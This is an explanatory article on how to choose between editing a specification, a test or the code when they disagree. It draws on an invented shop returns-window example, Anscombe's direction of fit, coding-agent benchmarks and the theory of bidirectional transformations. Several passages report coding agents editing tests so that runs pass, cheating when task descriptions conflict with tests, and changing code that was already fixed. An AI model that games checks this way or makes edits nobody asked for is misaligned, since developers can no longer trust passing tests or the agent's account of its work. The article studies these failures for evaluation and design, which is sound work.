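# Which to change when a specification and its implementation disagree

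## Specifications, tests and code as records of the same decisions

A software project records what its system should do in several places. Any file or record that states this or carries it out is called an artifact. A specification is an artifact that states what the system should do, such as a requirements document. The implementation is the code that produces the system's behaviour. A test is a short program that runs part of the implementation, compares the outcome with an expected one, and reports a pass or a failure. Help pages and the instruction files that developers write for AI tools are also artifacts.

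Specifications, tests and code should agree because they record the same decisions. But people change one and forget another, and eventually someone has to choose which to edit. That choice may now fall to a coding agent, a program built around a language model that reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, checks the results and continues until it treats the task as done. Developers often ask an agent to make the files agree without saying which one to change. For example, an agent could satisfy the common request "Fix the failing test" by editing either the code or the test.

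### A shop's returns window

The following example is invented. An online shop takes back goods for a fixed number of days after purchase, and four artifacts in its project contain that number. (A commit, in the table, is a saved change to a project's files, normally with a message that explains it.)

| Artifact | Date | Where the number came from | Returns window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements document | March | The product owner, who decides what the shop's software should do, wrote it | 60 days |
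| Test | March | A developer wrote it from the requirements document | 60 days |
| Constant in the code | June | A developer set it in a commit with no stated reason | 20 days |
| Help page | June | A script generated it from the constant | 20 days |

The test fails because it compares the code's 20 with 60. At least two histories could explain the mismatch. Perhaps the shop's managers shortened the window in June, a developer changed the constant, and nobody updated the document or the test. Or perhaps the developer typed the wrong number, or set 20 for a trial and forgot to undo it. The four files are identical in both histories, so any rule that picks a number from the files alone will pick the same number in both, and in one of them that number will be wrong.

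The difference between 60 and 20 fits both kinds of history equally well, but a rule like that can still be right more often than not if one kind is much more common than the other. An agent can also look beyond the four files, at old messages or neighbouring commits, for evidence of which kind it is dealing with.

The four artifacts contain only two independent records of the returns window, one from March and one from June. The developer copied the test's number from the document, and the script copied the help page's number from the constant. Counting the artifacts on each side therefore doesn't help, and even a three-to-one split would mean little more than the current two against two.

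### What can lie behind a failing test

Testing tools report a mismatch as a failure, so people naturally look for the fault in the code. Several benchmarks from 2026 have needed rules for checking for faults outside the code.

*TestSuiteBench* (2026), which examines test suites that coding agents write from specifications, sorts failed tests by cause. Some runs never reached the program, so their failures reveal nothing about its behaviour. In other cases the test is at fault: the agent misread a sentence of the specification, demanded an exact value that was incidental, or wrote a check that passes or fails depending on timing. In others, the specification doesn't cover the behaviour that the agent assumed. Under the paper's rules, a failure is blamed on the specification only where clearer wording would plausibly have prevented it, and anyone who blames the test has to quote the sentence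 in the specification that shows the test's expectation doesn't follow.

This kind of sorting is possible because the benchmark has a reference program whose behaviour counts as correct. The shop has no such program, and its own code is one of the things in dispute.

A test can also be stricter than the specification behind it. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) checks for this by listing everything the tests require of a fix and marking each requirement as settled by the specification, settled by convention or existing code, or open. If a test accepts only one answer to an open question, it can reject a correct fix. Suppose the shop's test also required the constant to have a particular name that the document never mentions. A developer could implement the 60 days correctly under another name and still fail the test. The paper's scoring counts this against the test, even if most developers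 would have chosen the required name, because the test rejects a reasonable alternative.

*PROBE* (2026), a comparison of the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, distinguishes whether a behaviour was present in the code from whether it was wrong. If maintainers had to change certain tests when they made a fix, that is evidence about whether the old behaviour was wrong, but not about whether it was present. In the shop, reading the constant shows that the code applies 20 days, but not whether 20 is a mistake.

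### Direction of fit

A well-known example in section 32 of G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shows how two records can have the same contents but differ in where the mistake lies when they don't match what happened. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If "butter" is on the shopping list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he would hardly correct it by changing the word on the list to "margarine". But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. On Anscombe's account, it doesn't matter whether the man wrote the list himself or got it from his wife, because the list bears the same relation to what he buys whether it is an intention or an order.

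In the version of the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, the shopper's list and the detective's list contain exactly the same items by the time both men reach the checkout. A stranger could not tell from the words whose list was whose. But whose list it is determines how to repair a mismatch between list and basket. As Michael Thompson puts it in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective alters his list, and the shopper alters the contents of the basket.

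This difference is usually called direction of fit. Assertions and predictions have to match the world, whereas the world has to match a command. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, traces an early use of the phrase, which is not Anscombe's, to J. L. Austin and its arrival in the philosophy of mind to John Searle.

In software, the part of the world that matters is mostly the system's behaviour. The shop's requirements document works like the shopper's list, so if the behaviour doesn't match it, by default the behaviour should change. The help page works like the detective's record because it describes to customers what the shop does. If the shop does something else, the page needs correcting.

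A test can resemble either the shopper's list or the detective's record. The shop's developer wrote the March test from the document to hold the code to it, so that test is like the list. But developers also write tests that capture whatever the code currently does, so that nobody changes it later without noticing. These are closer to the record. The two kinds can be identical line by line, so one has to know why somebody wrote a test to know which kind it is.

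The constant is harder to classify because it is part of what the shop actually does but may also record a decision. Suppose the managers did decide on 20 days in June, and told a developer in the corridor. Then the constant is the only written trace of that decision, and an agent that "corrects" it to 60 erases the managers' instruction along with the behaviour.

One file can hold statements of both kinds. A requirements document might say both "customers may return goods for 60 days" and "the warehouse handles about a hundred returns a week". If the warehouse starts handling three hundred, the document should be updated to match. Grammar doesn't reliably show which kind a sentence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat in the same words. Similarly, "The shop accepts returns for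 60 days" could be a rule for the developers or a description of what they built. An agent that decides the direction of fit once for a file containing both kinds will therefore get it wrong for some sentences.

Anscombe's verdict on the shopper applies only if the mismatch alone constitutes the mistake. The list itself can also be wrong. The wife may have written "butter" when she meant margarine, just as a product owner may have typed 60 for 30. Anscombe also describes a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He comes home without it, and Frost stresses that on Anscombe's view he has made no mistake in performance. The software counterpart is a requirement that no code could satisfy. The code and the document differ, but no developer has done anything wrong, and only changing the document can make them agree.

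Frost thinks the idea of direction of fit is hopeless, at least as a theory of the mind. It presents belief and desire as mirror images, and Frost argues that they are not. One of Frost's arguments is that it is petulant to insist that jeans that no longer fit *ought* to fit, because demands apply to agents, and jeans cannot recognise a demand or act on it. This objection matters little for software, where the idea is used only to say where a correction belongs, and Frost keeps Anscombe's distinction between a mistake in judgment and a mistake in performance. But the objection does help clarify the common claim that "the code ought to match the specification", which is shorthand for a duty on some person or agent who can edit the code and may also be able to edit the specification.

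Direction of fit doesn't help when both statements are requirements. If the product owner's document specifies 60 days and a legal department policy specifies 30, developers need to know which is the authoritative artifact, meaning the one that people must change the others to match, on a given matter and for a given time. Some projects settle this in advance by writing down which artifact takes precedence.

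### Live and derived artifacts

A derived artifact is one that a person or a program computed or copied from another and can rebuild from that source. Deleting a derived artifact such as the help page loses nothing, because the script can produce it again. A change to the page has to be made in the constant, because the script's next run will overwrite any hand edit with the constant's value.

An artifact is live if people may still record new decisions in it. The requirements document is live if the product owner still edits it. The constant also counts as live, because the June commit may contain a decision that exists nowhere else. Overwriting a live artifact can destroy the only record of a decision, which can then be recovered only if the person who made it can be found and still remembers it.

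A derived artifact can become live. The March test began as a copy of the number in the document, and a developer could have rewritten it from the document in a minute. Suppose that in April, after a conversation that left no other record, somebody added a line to the test that gives Christmas presents a longer window. The test is now live, because regenerating it from the document would lose that rule. A generated help page also becomes live once an employee corrects it by hand. A comment such as "generated, do not edit" at the top of a file is evidence that the file is derived, but people sometimes ignore such comments.

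### The possible responses

Faced with the failing test, an agent has these options:

- Change the code. The agent sets the constant to 60 and reruns the script for the help page, and all four artifacts agree. If June's 20 was a slip, this is the right repair. If the managers chose 20, the agent has reversed their decision and given every customer 40 extra days.
- Change the test. With 20 in place of 60, the test passes. The document still has 60, so the conflict remains, except that no tool reports it any more.
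- Change the specification. The agent writes 20 into the requirements document. The test still fails, and if nobody with authority over the returns policy chose 20, the document now attributes to the product owner a decision that the product owner never made.
- Change several artifacts. Putting 20 into both the document and the test brings about full agreement, just as putting 60 into the code and the help page does. A customer with a parcel to return on day 40 gets opposite answers from the two repairs.
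- Escalate, which means to stop and report the conflict to someone entitled to settle it. Here that is probably the product owner. Escalation costs a delay and some of a person's attention, and an agent working through the night may have nobody to ask until morning.

Escalation is the only option that doesn't require guessing which of the June histories is true, but it isn't always the best choice. An agent that escalated every misspelt comment would be useless, and a project's history often makes one answer much more likely than the other.

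Most of these options can look like success, which is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Suppose a developer judges an agent by running the tests to see whether the artifacts agree. The agent can then succeed by editing the standard it is judged by, since changing 60 to 20 in the test produces the same pass as changing 20 to 60 in the code. Researchers have measured how often coding agents do this kind of thing. Forbidding agents to edit tests would prevent it, but would also force them to change correct code to match a mistaken test. Asking the agent to review its own choice isn't dependable either, because, as *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the agent may judge the choice by the same premises that led to it and accept it again. The developer needs a reason other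 than a passing test run to prefer one edit to the other.

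## Establishing that two artifacts really disagree

A failing test doesn't prove that two artifacts conflict. The specification may not cover the tested behaviour, the test run may have gone wrong, or somebody may have already fixed the problem. In these cases, an agent that starts by asking which side to change will edit something that needed a different repair or no repair.

*TestSuiteBench* sorts failed tests by cause, which separates most of these cases. To get clear specifications for 165 open-source programs, its developers had agents write new programs and new tests from draft specifications, traced each failure to a cause, and revised the draft when it was the cause. They stopped when the specifications accounted for fewer than 5% of the failures of newly written tests. The table lists the causes, with invented examples from the shop.

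| Cause of the failure | A case from the shop | What happens to the specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | The document has 60 days, and a newly written program applies 20 | Nothing |
| Test | The document has 60 days, and a newly written test expects a refusal on day 45 | Nothing |
| Gap in the specification | The document doesn't settle in whose time zone day 60 ends, and a new test assumes the customer's | An agent adds the missing detail |
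| Contradiction in the specification | The document has 60 days, and the original program applies 20 | An agent corrects the sentence |
| Error | The test's database never started, so the test never reached the returns code | Nothing |
| Unknown | The log breaks off before the comparison | A person reviews the case |

The table twice lists a document with 60 and a program with 20, once as a fault in the program and once as a fault in the document. The verdicts differ only because the benchmark treats the original program as correct by definition.

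### Gaps and contradictions

*TestSuiteBench* requires more evidence for a contradiction than for a gap. The agent that classifies a failure must quote the sentence of the specification that conflicts with the test, run the failing command on the original program, and report the result. The verdict doesn't count if the quoted sentence doesn't appear word for word in the specification. A specification that is vague or omits the behaviour has at most a gap, and it has none if the most natural reading leads to the right behaviour. The agent must also judge each failure from that failure's log, because tests in the same file often fail for different reasons.

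*SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify incomplete client requirements, gives its judging model a similar rule: "Missing details alone are not contradictions." The judge must also ignore statements that somebody has clearly corrected or withdrawn. If the shop's product owner wrote 45 days and then crossed it out and wrote 60, the 45 would not count as conflicting with anything.

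Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, make the idea of a gap more exact. For a given coding task, let B(T) be the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the written task requires, and B(G) everything that a reference solution does. In a well-formed task, each of these sets contains the one before it:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The required behaviour B(P) includes what the text states outright and what follows from the text together with the project's documented behaviour. The reference solution's behaviour B(G) includes all of B(P), plus the choices its programmer had to make because the text left them open. A program that makes those choices differently doesn't contradict the text.

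In one of the tasks that Yao and colleagues examined, users could specify an output file by putting its name after a colon, as in "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv". The task's text didn't specify what to do if the file name itself contained a colon. The reference solution handled such names, but many agents' solutions didn't. TestJack attributes this difference to the task's text and doesn't fail the solutions for it.

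Real tests often fall outside B(P). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by engineers of 138 tasks from a benchmark built on real bug reports. The tasks were chosen because one of OpenAI's models often failed them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the description left open. One test for the Python tool Pylint imported a function named "get_annotation", which appears nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality missing from the description. A test for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, covered three bugs although the description mentioned only one. Another 5.1% had flaws of other kinds. So most of the flaws were gaps in the description, at least among tasks that the model often failed.

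OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. It distinguishes task descriptions that omit what the tests require from those that point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The repair depends on whether the two artifacts contradict each other or there is only a gap. If they contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong about what the system should do. With a gap, both may be right about what they cover, and somebody still has to decide what neither settles. In the time zone case, an agent that "corrects" the document to match the test has made that decision without telling anyone.

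The opposite mistake is to infer agreement from a passing test. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 solutions that had passed every test in their respective benchmarks. An agent looked for requirements that each solution might violate and wrote new tests for them, keeping only tests that the reference solution passed. They found violations in 1,545 solutions (34.4%).

### Failures that come from the test run

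A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. Suppose a test at the shop records a purchase, then works out the date 60 days from now and tries to return the goods. If midnight falls between the two steps, the return arrives on day 61 and the test fails. The document and the code still agree on the 60-day limit, so an agent that changes the limit in either one to make the test pass will make them disagree.

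The usual remedy is to run the test again, which can take a lot of computing time. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the software company SAP uses 500 hours of computing a day on reruns for one product's main branch. A test that fails and then passes when nothing else has changed is flaky, but a test that keeps failing may be flaky too. An earlier study ran whole test suites 10,000 times and still missed some flaky tests.

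Reading a test is a poor substitute for rerunning it. Gültekin and colleagues collected 86 flaky tests that exercise whole systems, each of which had both passed and failed on the same commit. The test code and log were enough to identify the cause for only 42% of them, and the rest needed further evidence from running the system. The test in the original shop example compares a fixed 60 with a fixed 20, so one rerun should be enough to convince a developer that the mismatch is real.

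A sound test can also fail because of its environment, for example if it needs a network connection that the agent's sandbox blocks or a different version of Python. *TestSuiteBench* classifies a failure caused by a missing network as "error" and never counts it as evidence about the specification or the program. The classifying agent may repair a broken test fixture, such as a missing input file, and rerun the test to learn what the program does, but it has to declare the repair.

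### Problems that somebody has already fixed

A request can also be out of date. Suppose a customer complains on Monday that the shop refused a return on day 30, and a developer sets the constant back to 60 on Tuesday. When an agent picks up the complaint on Wednesday, the artifacts already agree, so the agent should leave the code alone.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents leave code alone when a reported bug has already been fixed. Their benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers committed the correct fix for each task, then gave the agent the original bug report. Agents could add tests and documentation, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. The five models, from late 2025 and early 2026, made such changes in 35 to 65% of cases. These conditions were favourable because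 the agents had a working environment and the fix was in the most recent commit.

The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table shows how often each correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bug report by itself | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
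| Reproduce the problem, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the problem first didn't help by itself. Under the last two instructions, Sonnet recognised about equally often that the bug was already fixed (in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but it was much more likely to act on this when the instruction presented doing nothing as an acceptable result. In a blog post on an earlier run, ETH SRI, the research group behind FixedBench, describes a model that found the commit with the fix but still changed unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist.

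Checking the project's history seems to be a good habit. With the plain bug report, Sonnet checked it in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly held back and 31.4% of the runs where it made unnecessary edits. When the researchers removed both the history and the ready-made environment, the share of runs in which the model correctly held back fell to 50.0% for Sonnet and 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.

But the instruction that worked best, an explicit option to change nothing, also led the models to leave faulty code alone more often. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared another 150 tasks in which an earlier fix was wrong, so the code still needed work. With the plain bug report, Sonnet left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the option, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The option seems to have made the models less likely to edit in general, and only partly better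 at recognising when no edit was needed. Even with the plain report, both models left wrong fixes alone more often than right ones, although the two sets of tasks differ. An agent that finds a recent commit about the returns window therefore still has to check that the commit made the change its message describes.

### Proving that no program can satisfy both

Suppose the failure is repeatable, nobody has fixed it, and the specification covers the behaviour. The code may be wrong, in which case a better program would satisfy both the specification and the test. Or the specification and the test may be incompatible, so that no program could satisfy both. Running the existing code can't show which is the case.

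Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to prove incompatibility before a coding agent starts work, partly because agents often cheat when a task's description and tests conflict. Their system uses Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs, whose proofs a small program called the kernel can check. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean. This is a function that returns the intended output for each input. If the model could see the tests, it might copy a mistake from them into the specification, and the conflict would disappear.
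2. The same model, in a separate role, translates the tests into Lean. Its instructions are to preserve what each test demands, without repairing or judging it.
3. In a third role, the model writes a connector. For each test, the connector constructs the corresponding input for the specification, runs the specification on it, and compares the output with what the test demands. It has to build the input from the test's scenario and never from the demanded answer. If the specification can't represent the scenario, the connector should return no result.
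4. An ordinary program assembles the pieces, and Lean checks whether the connector handled every test and whether at least one test failed.

The goal is to establish this formula, in which *f* ranges over possible implementations:

¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

A formal specification and formal tests disagree when no implementation can satisfy both. One calculation is enough to prove this, because the specification fixes the output for a given input. If a test demands a different output, every program that satisfies the specification fails that test.

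One of the paper's examples comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The description for the task django-14373 requires a date function to pad years to four digits with leading zeros, so year 1 should print as "0001". The researchers changed the test to require "001".

The model that wrote the specification never saw this test. The specification's function converts the year to text and adds leading zeros until it has four characters. The connector runs the specification on the year 1 and gets "0001", but the translated test expects the altered value "001". The test also covers the year 999, where the specification's "0999" matches the unaltered expected value. Because the connector handled both cases and one failed, Lean accepts the proof that the specification and test disagree. No program can satisfy both, since they require different output for the year 1.

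Biyani and Dvijotham distinguish five levels of evidence for a conflict:

- A model judges that there is one.
- Somebody runs an executable specification and observes that it disagrees with a test.
- Generated tests look for disagreement over many inputs. The paper includes this level for completeness and doesn't evaluate it.
- Lean checks a proof.
- A person also compares the formal files with the original description and tests.

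The second level is enough for the shop, because anyone can write "accept returns up to day 60" as a one-line function and run it. A proof is more useful when the specification is long. For a Django task about reading dates in web traffic, the model wrote a 192-line specification covering three date formats, and Lean confirmed that an altered test required 38 seconds where the specification gave 37.

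### How often SpecGuard finds a conflict

For the main experiment, Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the descriptions. They measured false alarms on the original tasks. For comparison, they asked a model to inspect each task for a conflict and took the majority of five votes.

| Method and model | Conflict detected | Conflict proved | Conflict missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
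| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard missed 8.1% of conflicts and the judge missed 39.8%. SpecGuard missed fewer because it gave no verdict on about a third of the tasks, whereas the judge always gave one. The judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms.

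How useful this is depends on what a developer does with the inconclusive tasks. Holding them back along with the detected conflicts would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. If the developer let them through, SpecGuard would stop only 57.0% of the conflicted tasks, slightly fewer than the judge. SpecGuard's clearer advantage is that it gives a proof anyone can recheck for about half of the conflicts. It also cost less, at $0.26 per task against $0.84 for the judge's five votes.

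### What a proof can miss

Lean checks the formal files, but not whether they mean the same as the English description and the Python tests. Biyani and Dvijotham therefore report a manual audit of 60 certificates (their term for the checked proofs), 15 from each model. The audit found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, while four of Kimi K3's and two of GPT-5.6 Sol's were spurious.

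One certificate, from a task for the plotting library Matplotlib, was vacuous. Saving a figure should have succeeded, but the altered test required an error. The specification could not represent an error as an outcome, so the connector should have returned no result. Instead, it reported a failed test without reading what the test required. Lean checked the resulting proof correctly, but the proof would have succeeded for any requirement, including the right one. The verdict was correct because there was a conflict, but the proof gave no reason to believe it. A developer could catch this kind of certificate by replacing the disputed requirement with the one in the description and running the proof again. If it still succeeds, it proves nothing about the test.

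In an audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% of the errors arose in the connector, 20% in the specification and 8% in the translation of the tests. None came from Lean's proof checking. Detection improved by 17 to 25 percentage points when the model that translated the tests could see both the original and the altered version, because the difference showed which demand was in dispute. If a conflict began with an edit to a test, developers can often get the same help from the project's version history.

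SpecGuard sometimes withholds a verdict because it fails at something it could in principle do. But in 51 of the 349 tasks, "inconclusive" is the right answer because the altered test concerns behaviour that the description never specifies. In one SymPy task, the description gives the dimensions that should result from stacking matrices, some of which have no rows or columns. The altered test requires 8 instead of 6 for an entry in a matrix product. The 8 is arithmetically wrong, but it doesn't contradict the description, which never mentions multiplication. SpecGuard's specification covered only stacking, so the connector returned no result for the product.

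With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard was inconclusive in 56.9% of runs on those 51 tasks but produced proofs of conflict in 32.0%. The scoring counts these proofs as successes because the researchers did alter the tests. But if the description really leaves the behaviour open, the proofs must rest on something else, perhaps the surrounding code. They may correctly identify a bad test without showing that it conflicts with the description.

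Biyani and Dvijotham also tested SpecGuard on 22 conflicts that nobody had planted. They searched GitHub for reports from 2026 of wrong or contradictory tests in Python projects, and people checked that each conflict was genuine. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine cases, with proofs for eight of them. It wrongly cleared one case and was inconclusive on twelve. It detected a smaller share of conflicts than on the altered tasks, though 22 cases are too few to show how much smaller. Developers had already noticed all of these conflicts, so the trial also doesn't show how well SpecGuard would find unreported ones.

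### What a proof leaves undecided

A proof that no program can satisfy both the description and the test does not show which of them contains the mistake. In the Django example, the proof does not show that years should have four digits.

SpecGuard identifies the test as wrong because Biyani and Dvijotham assume that the task description is authoritative. They treat the code as useful context that may be wrong, and the tests as files that a careless or hostile contributor may have changed. Their method does not protect against changes to the description. For the 22 natural cases, they wrote the descriptions from evidence of what the projects' developers intended, so people had in effect decided which artifact was authoritative before SpecGuard ran.

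At the shop, SpecGuard would compare the requirements document with the test, find 60 in both, and should report no conflict. That would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether the managers chose 20 days in June. If they did, and a developer updated the test to 20 but forgot to update the document, SpecGuard could prove a conflict. However, its trust assumption would lead it to treat the test as wrong, even though the test is correct.

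*TestSuiteBench* instead treats the original program as the authority, so a sentence in the specification that contradicts the program has to change. That suits researchers who want an accurate description of existing software, just as trusting the description suits a developer who fears that someone has tampered with the tests. The researchers would change the shop's document from 60 days to 20 to match the code, while the developer would keep it at 60.

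## What the theory of bidirectional transformations requires of a repair

A repair can make two artifacts agree and still be a bad repair. For example, an agent could remove any contradiction with the code by deleting the shop's requirements document and its test. Computer scientists have worked out conditions that rule out many bad repairs, mostly in the study of bidirectional transformations. A bidirectional transformation is an automated way to check whether two artifacts agree and to restore agreement by changing either one.

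*Theory and Practice of Networks of Models* (Stevens, 2021) gives three conditions for needing a bidirectional transformation: the information is in separate parts, more than one part is live, and a change in one live part may require a change in another. The shop's help page fails the second condition, because a script can always recompute it from the constant. The document and the constant meet all three.

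### Views and lenses

The theory grew out of the view-update problem in databases. A view is a simplified extract of some data, and people may want to edit the extract instead of the original. The problem is how to change the original to match the edited view.

*Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations* (Foster, Greenwald and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with an address book that has a phone number and a web address for Pat and for Chris. The view has only the names and phone numbers. Somebody changes Pat's number in the view, removes Chris and adds Jo. The updated address book should have Pat's new number and old web address, and Chris should be gone. The view can't supply a web address for Jo, so the program fills in a default.

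This takes two functions. The function get(*s*) computes the view from the source *s*. The function put(*v*, *s*) takes an edited view *v* and the old source *s*, and returns an updated source. It needs the old source because the view lacks some of the information, such as Pat's web address. A pair of such functions is a lens, and Foster and colleagues state three laws for lenses:

- **GetPut:** put(get(*s*), *s*) = *s*. If nobody has edited the view, writing it back must leave the source exactly as it was. The law forbids side effects. Suppose the source is a text with a number attached, and the view shows only the text. A put that resets the number to 0 every time breaks the law.
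- **PutGet:** get(put(*v*, *s*)) = *v*. After somebody writes an edited view back, a newly computed view must be identical to the edited one. The law forbids losing part of an edit. Suppose the source is only a text, and the view adds a number that is always 0. If somebody changes the number to 1, put has nowhere to store it, and the next view shows 0 again.
- **PutPut:** put(*v′*, put(*v*, *s*)) = put(*v′*, *s*). Writing back two edits in turn must give the same source as writing back only the later one. The law forbids lasting traces of the earlier edit. A put that raises a version number whenever the text changes breaks it, because two edits raise the number by two.

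Foster and colleagues require the first two laws and treat PutPut as optional, because many useful lenses, including the address book, break it. If somebody removes Chris from the view, writes it back, then restores Chris and writes it back again, Chris ends up with the default web address. *Lenses for Partially-Specified States (Extended Version)* (2026) still starts from GetPut and PutGet, under the names acceptability and consistency.

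Even together, the three laws usually allow more than one put. A program could give Jo a different default address, or work one out from Jo's name. Foster and colleagues therefore designed a programming language in which a programmer specifies get and the intended put at the same time.

### When each artifact has information of its own

A view contains nothing that its source lacks. Specifications and code are less tidy, since each usually contains things that the other doesn't. Stevens (2012), in *Observations relating to the equivalences induced on model sets by bidirectional transformations*, uses a symmetric form that covers this case. Let *M* be the set of all possible states of one artifact and *N* the set of all possible states of the other. A bidirectional transformation then has three parts:

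- a consistency relation *R*, the rule that says which pairs (*m*, *n*) count as agreeing;
- a function R→(*m*, *n*), which returns a new version of *n* that should agree with *m*;
- a function R←(*m*, *n*), which returns a new version of *m* that should agree with *n*.

Each function takes both artifacts as input but changes only one. Stevens proves that this is necessary in a set of slides, *Towards an algebraic theory of bidirectional transformations*. Suppose two versions of the shop's code have the same limit of 60 days but different log formats. Both agree with the document, so a repair should leave either one alone. But a function that took only the document as input would have to produce the same code each time, so it would overwrite at least one of them.

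Stevens defines three properties. A transformation is correct if its repairs always succeed:

R(*m*, R→(*m*, *n*)) and R(R←(*m*, *n*), *n*)

It is hippocratic if it leaves agreeing artifacts alone, as in the physician's rule to do no harm:

if R(*m*, *n*), then R→(*m*, *n*) = *n* and R←(*m*, *n*) = *m*

It is history-ignorant if a repair completely replaces the effect of an earlier repair in the same direction:

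R→(*m*, R→(*m′*, *n*)) = R→(*m*, *n*) and R←(R←(*m*, *n′*), *n*) = R←(*m*, *n*)

In the special case of a lens, the first two properties amount to PutGet and GetPut, and history ignorance adds PutPut. The coding agents that edited already repaired code in the FixedBench experiments broke the hippocratic rule.

History ignorance is the hardest to achieve. In Stevens's running example, every class (a named component of the planned program) in a design model must have at least one test class in the test suite. A developer deletes the class Foo from the model, and the repair deletes Foo's tests. The developer then realises the mistake and puts Foo back. The repair creates an empty test class for it, but the original test code is gone. Stevens proves that history ignorance requires the information that matters for agreement to be independent of everything else in each artifact. In this example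 it isn't, because test code can't survive without the class it belongs to. A project with version control can recover the lost tests from an earlier commit, but that relies on a record outside the two artifacts.

### The returns window worked through

The shop's case is simple enough to check by hand. Let the requirements document be a pair (*w*, *e*), where *w* is the returns window and *e* is the explanatory notes around it. Let the code be a pair (*l*, *g*), where *l* is the limit that it applies and *g* is the format in which it logs returns. The document has nothing about logs, and the code has no notes. The two agree if the numbers match:

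R((*w*, *e*), (*l*, *g*)) holds exactly when *w* = *l*

The obvious repairs copy the number across and leave the rest alone:

- Code repair: R→((*w*, *e*), (*l*, *g*)) = (*w*, *g*)
- Document repair: R←((*w*, *e*), (*l*, *g*)) = (*l*, *e*)

The document is (60, *e*) and the code is (20, *g*). The code repair changes the code to (60, *g*), and the document repair changes the document to (20, *e*).

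| Property | Code repair | Document repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The code's limit becomes *w*, which matches the document | The document's window becomes *l*, which matches the code |
| Hippocratic | If *w* = *l* already, then (*w*, *g*) = (*l*, *g*), so nothing changes | If *w* = *l* already, then (*l*, *e*) = (*w*, *e*), so nothing changes |
| History-ignorant | Setting the limit to 45 and then to 60 gives (60, *g*), the same as setting it to 60 at once | Setting the window to 45 and then to 20 gives (20, *e*), the same as setting it to 20 at once |

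Both repairs satisfy every law. The laws can't favour one artifact over the other in any example, because each law has one half for each direction and the halves are mirror images. Swapping the labels "document" and "code" would leave the laws unchanged. The laws also specify how each function must behave, but not when to use it. The transformation includes both R→ and R←, so somebody still has to decide which one to run.

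The literature mostly treats that decision as already made. *Towards a Principle of Least Surprise for Bidirectional Transformations* (Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues, 2015) explicitly assumes that a repair takes one artifact as authoritative and changes the other. In *A Generic Scheme and Properties of Bidirectional Transformations* (Pacheco, Macedo and colleagues, 2013), two artifacts start out in agreement, somebody updates one, and the transformation carries the update to the other. This definition excludes systems that reconcile artifacts after people have changed both. If a tool of this kind had been running on the shop's files since March, it would have detected one update, the June change to the constant, and written 20 into the document, which would be right only if the managers had actually shortened the window.

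The laws do exclude some bad repairs. Suppose an agent sets the code's limit to match the document but also resets the log format to its default whenever it makes a repair. This is correct, because the numbers match afterwards, and hippocratic, because the agent does nothing when they already match. Stevens's slides include a similar transformation, which discards composers' dates whenever two lists of them disagree, and call such cases "utterly insane". History ignorance excludes the agent's repair. If the document and code both start at 20, and the product owner changes the document to 60 and then back to 20, with a repair after each change, the limit returns to 20 but the original log format is lost.

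Correctness also excludes the repair that changes only the test, because the document and the code still disagree. But if the developer has chosen only "the code passes its tests" as *R*, changing the test is a correct repair.

### The test as a view of the specification

The March test is a copy of one number in the document, so it fits the definition of a view. For a document *s* = (*w*, *e*), the function get returns the test's expected number:

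get((*w*, *e*)) = *w*

Writing an edited test back replaces the window and keeps the notes:

put(*v*, (*w*, *e*)) = (*v*, *e*)

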